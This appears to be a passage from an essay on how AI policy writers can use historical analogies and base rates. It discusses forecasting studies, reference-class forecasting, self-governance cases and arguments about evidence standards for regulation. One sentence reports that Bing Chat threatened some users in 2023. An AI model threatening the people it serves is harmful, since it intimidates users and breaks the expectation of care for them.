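Policy writers rarely have time for archival research, but they can trace the two or three claims their argument depends on to their sources. For Cortés, these are the number of native soldiers at the siege and the date smallpox arrived. For Challenger, they are what the engineers wrote the night before the launch and which flights they left off their charts. If the only source for a claim is a later recollection, the writer should say so and note whether the witness had anything to gain, as the conquistadors did.

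A historian of the period can catch what a careful amateur will miss, such as a fact that every popular account omits. Two questions seem especially useful to ask the historian: what did I leave out, and which of your colleagues would disagree with you? Historians have their own loyalties, as the quarrel over Bethe and Garwin shows, so one reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a case study is sound. The author also has to respond to the reviewer's objections. Mueller objected to the internet history in the California report before the final version was published, but that version kept the disputed claim.

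### Evidence that structure helps

Experts are poor at predicting how conflicts end when they rely on unaided judgement, and Green and Armstrong's study of such forecasts warns that they "lead people into false confidence", according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. In a companion paper, *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a structured method improves these forecasts. They asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, including one in which a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The descriptions ran to no more than two pages and disguised the parties where necessary.

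One group of experts chose an outcome from a list of three to six. Others first described similar conflicts they knew, rated how similar each was from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to an outcome on the list. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one. The 2004 version of the paper gives the share of correct forecasts for each conflict.

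| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket distribution | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dam dispute | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
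| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The structured forecasts were better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from the conflicts over players' pay and the dam. In the other six, the average improvement was about five points. The probability of so large an overall difference by chance was 4% on a one-sided test, and would be about 9% on a two-sided test, which allows for structure doing harm. Green and Armstrong also tried four other reasonable rules for turning analogies into forecasts, and these scored only 39% or 40%. They had chosen their main rule in advance, but a different choice would have roughly halved the gain.

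Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and who had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time, based on 23 forecasts. Neither long experience as a conflict specialist nor discussing the problem with colleagues improved accuracy. In 22 cases experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, and they were right in 25% of them, while the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%. This suggests that people who have rated their cases should hesitate before overruling them.

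The main weakness is how Green and Armstrong grouped the experts. They did not assign them at random, and they counted those who could not think of an analogy as unaided. Those experts did slightly better than the other unaided experts, so moving them there did not create the gain. But the remaining experts all knew of similar conflicts, and may have been better informed in other ways. The experiment also concerned pay disputes and takeovers, which have many close parallels, so its results are more relevant to whether a government will accept inspections of its AI companies than to what happens if AI systems become much more capable than people.

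### Starting from the base rate

Green and Armstrong's experts used whatever cases they could remember. A forecaster can instead begin with a count of what happened in a whole class of similar cases, which is the idea of reference-class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
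2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman discovered the need to compare a case with similar ones while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues estimated that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, that none of the others had taken less than seven years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight years. The expert had known these facts but had not thought of them while looking at the details of the plan.

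Flyvbjerg applied reference class forecasting to public works, where rail projects had cost on average 45% more than forecast and roads 20% more. In 2004 consultants used his figures to check the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Based on the record of other rail projects, the consultants calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. The city opened a shortened tram line in 2014 for about £776 million, but it followed a different route from the one the consultants had checked, and one project would prove little in any case. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) provides better evidence. It compares the method with the usual ones on real projects and finds it the most accurate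 for both cost and time.

In AI strategy, the method suits questions that have precedents, such as how long a new international inspectorate takes to set up. The IAEA was founded about four years after Eisenhower proposed it. The chemical weapons inspectorate began work in 1997, four years after governments signed its founding treaty. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and had not come into force 25 years later. These three cases are only a start, since the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) suggests at least 20 to 30. Still, anyone who promises an AI inspectorate within a year should explain why it would be so much faster. The set of cases also has to include failed attempts, such as the Baruch Plan, just as the curriculum expert had to count the teams that gave up.

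Flyvbjerg admits that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to the most serious fears about AI. He also thinks that many forecasters deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved, and that a better method will not help people who do not want accuracy. He recommends independent review of forecasts and penalties for misleading ones. Someone paid to argue for or against AI rules has a similar reason to prefer one vivid story to a list of thirty cases.

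### A study of self-governance that publishes its method

A 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post presenting case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk follows several of these rules. It examines when scientists and companies restrain a technology without waiting for governments, using six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. The author explained the choice of methods and published the raw data in a spreadsheet. The cases suggested that such efforts are more likely when the risk is prominent, the government looks ready to step in, the field is small, and journals, large consumer-facing firms and respected scientists support them.

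An outside reader can check this study in a way that isn't possible with most arguments from history. The author compared the cases on common features and presented the lessons as hypotheses worth investigating, which is about as much as six cases can support.

Selection remains its weakest premise. In all six cases, people tried to govern themselves, so the cases cannot show how often the same conditions led to no such attempt. Suppose five of the six came from small fields. That would be mild evidence that smallness helps, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, if only half of all worrying technologies come from small fields, but no evidence if five in six do. A reader cannot work out the true share from the six cases, which also weakens the cause premise.

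The tobacco industry may be a counterexample to claims about what makes restraint more likely. By the mid-1960s the danger of smoking was well known, respected scientists had confirmed it, a handful of companies controlled the American market and Congress was considering rules, yet the companies still paid for statements that stressed uncertainty. One such case does not refute a claim about likelihood, but ten might. To find them, a researcher could list every technology that scientists publicly warned about in one journal over 50 years and record whether any effort at restraint followed.

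The study also explains why efforts at self-governance begin, rather than why they succeed. It counts Szilard's 1939 campaign as self-governance, although Joliot's refusal ruined it. A reader who wants AI companies to keep an agreement needs cases sorted by whether the agreement lasted.

### Whether strict standards favour inaction

A careful search for cases takes months, and a government may have to decide sooner. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They say the available evidence is already skewed because companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong.

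They also argue from history that industries facing regulation call for more research to delay it. They print three statements urging caution about regulation and invite readers to guess the sources. The sources are a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress writing about California's AI bill in 2024. The statements are strikingly similar, but people ask for more evidence whether or not a danger is real. Those who asked for it about power lines and cancer were right, since Gelman reports a consensus that electrical wiring has no effect. The resemblance therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it barely changes the probability that AI is dangerous.

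Their account of Challenger also breaks the rule on the record. They write that nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings, but Thiokol's engineers gave the warning the night before the launch, and their managers overruled them. They also counted only Challenger's own flights, when the shuttle programme had completed 24.

Casper and colleagues' main argument does not depend on these stories. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Even when ignorance about risks is a reason to postpone a ban, it is a reason to adopt rules that produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 has since enacted versions of some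 of them.

The objection is much weaker if we separate the standard for believing a lesson from the standard for acting under risk. A lesson deserves belief in proportion to the evidence. An action is worth taking if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes, which can be true even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose a danger would do 50 units of harm, and a ban that prevents it would do 10. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20%. A government that starts at 10% and hears a good story with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves to about 14%, and still should not impose the ban. The story would change the decision only for measures that do between 5 and about 7 units of harm.

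Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and always reveals in time whether the danger is real. There is a 10% chance that it is, and in that case the government imposes a ban at a cost of 10 and avoids a loss of 50, for a gain of 40. The reporting rule is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3 on average, while an immediate ban is worth 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5. The government can justify the reporting rule at any probability above 2.5%, without relying on the tobacco case.

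This calculation depends on how likely the warning is to arrive in time. If reports reveal the danger before the harm only one time in four, the reporting rule is worth nothing on average. If, in addition, the harm is 200 instead of 50, an immediate ban is worth 10 and the reporting rule about 4, so the government should impose the ban even though it thinks the danger is probably not real. People who disagree about urgent measures for AI often disagree about the size of the harm and the chance of a timely warning. Evidence about how AI systems fail bears on both more directly than most history does.

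Casper and colleagues consider process rules a light burden, and point out that the largest developers have already promised to do some of what the rules would require. That is less reassuring for small companies. Reports are also useful only if officials have the staff to read them. Critics fear that reporting will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is a proper use of evidence.

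People who want the United States to race for advanced AI cite the Manhattan Project and, like their opponents, say there is no time to wait. A government that relaxed its standards for the tobacco case because of urgency would have to relax them for the Manhattan Project too.
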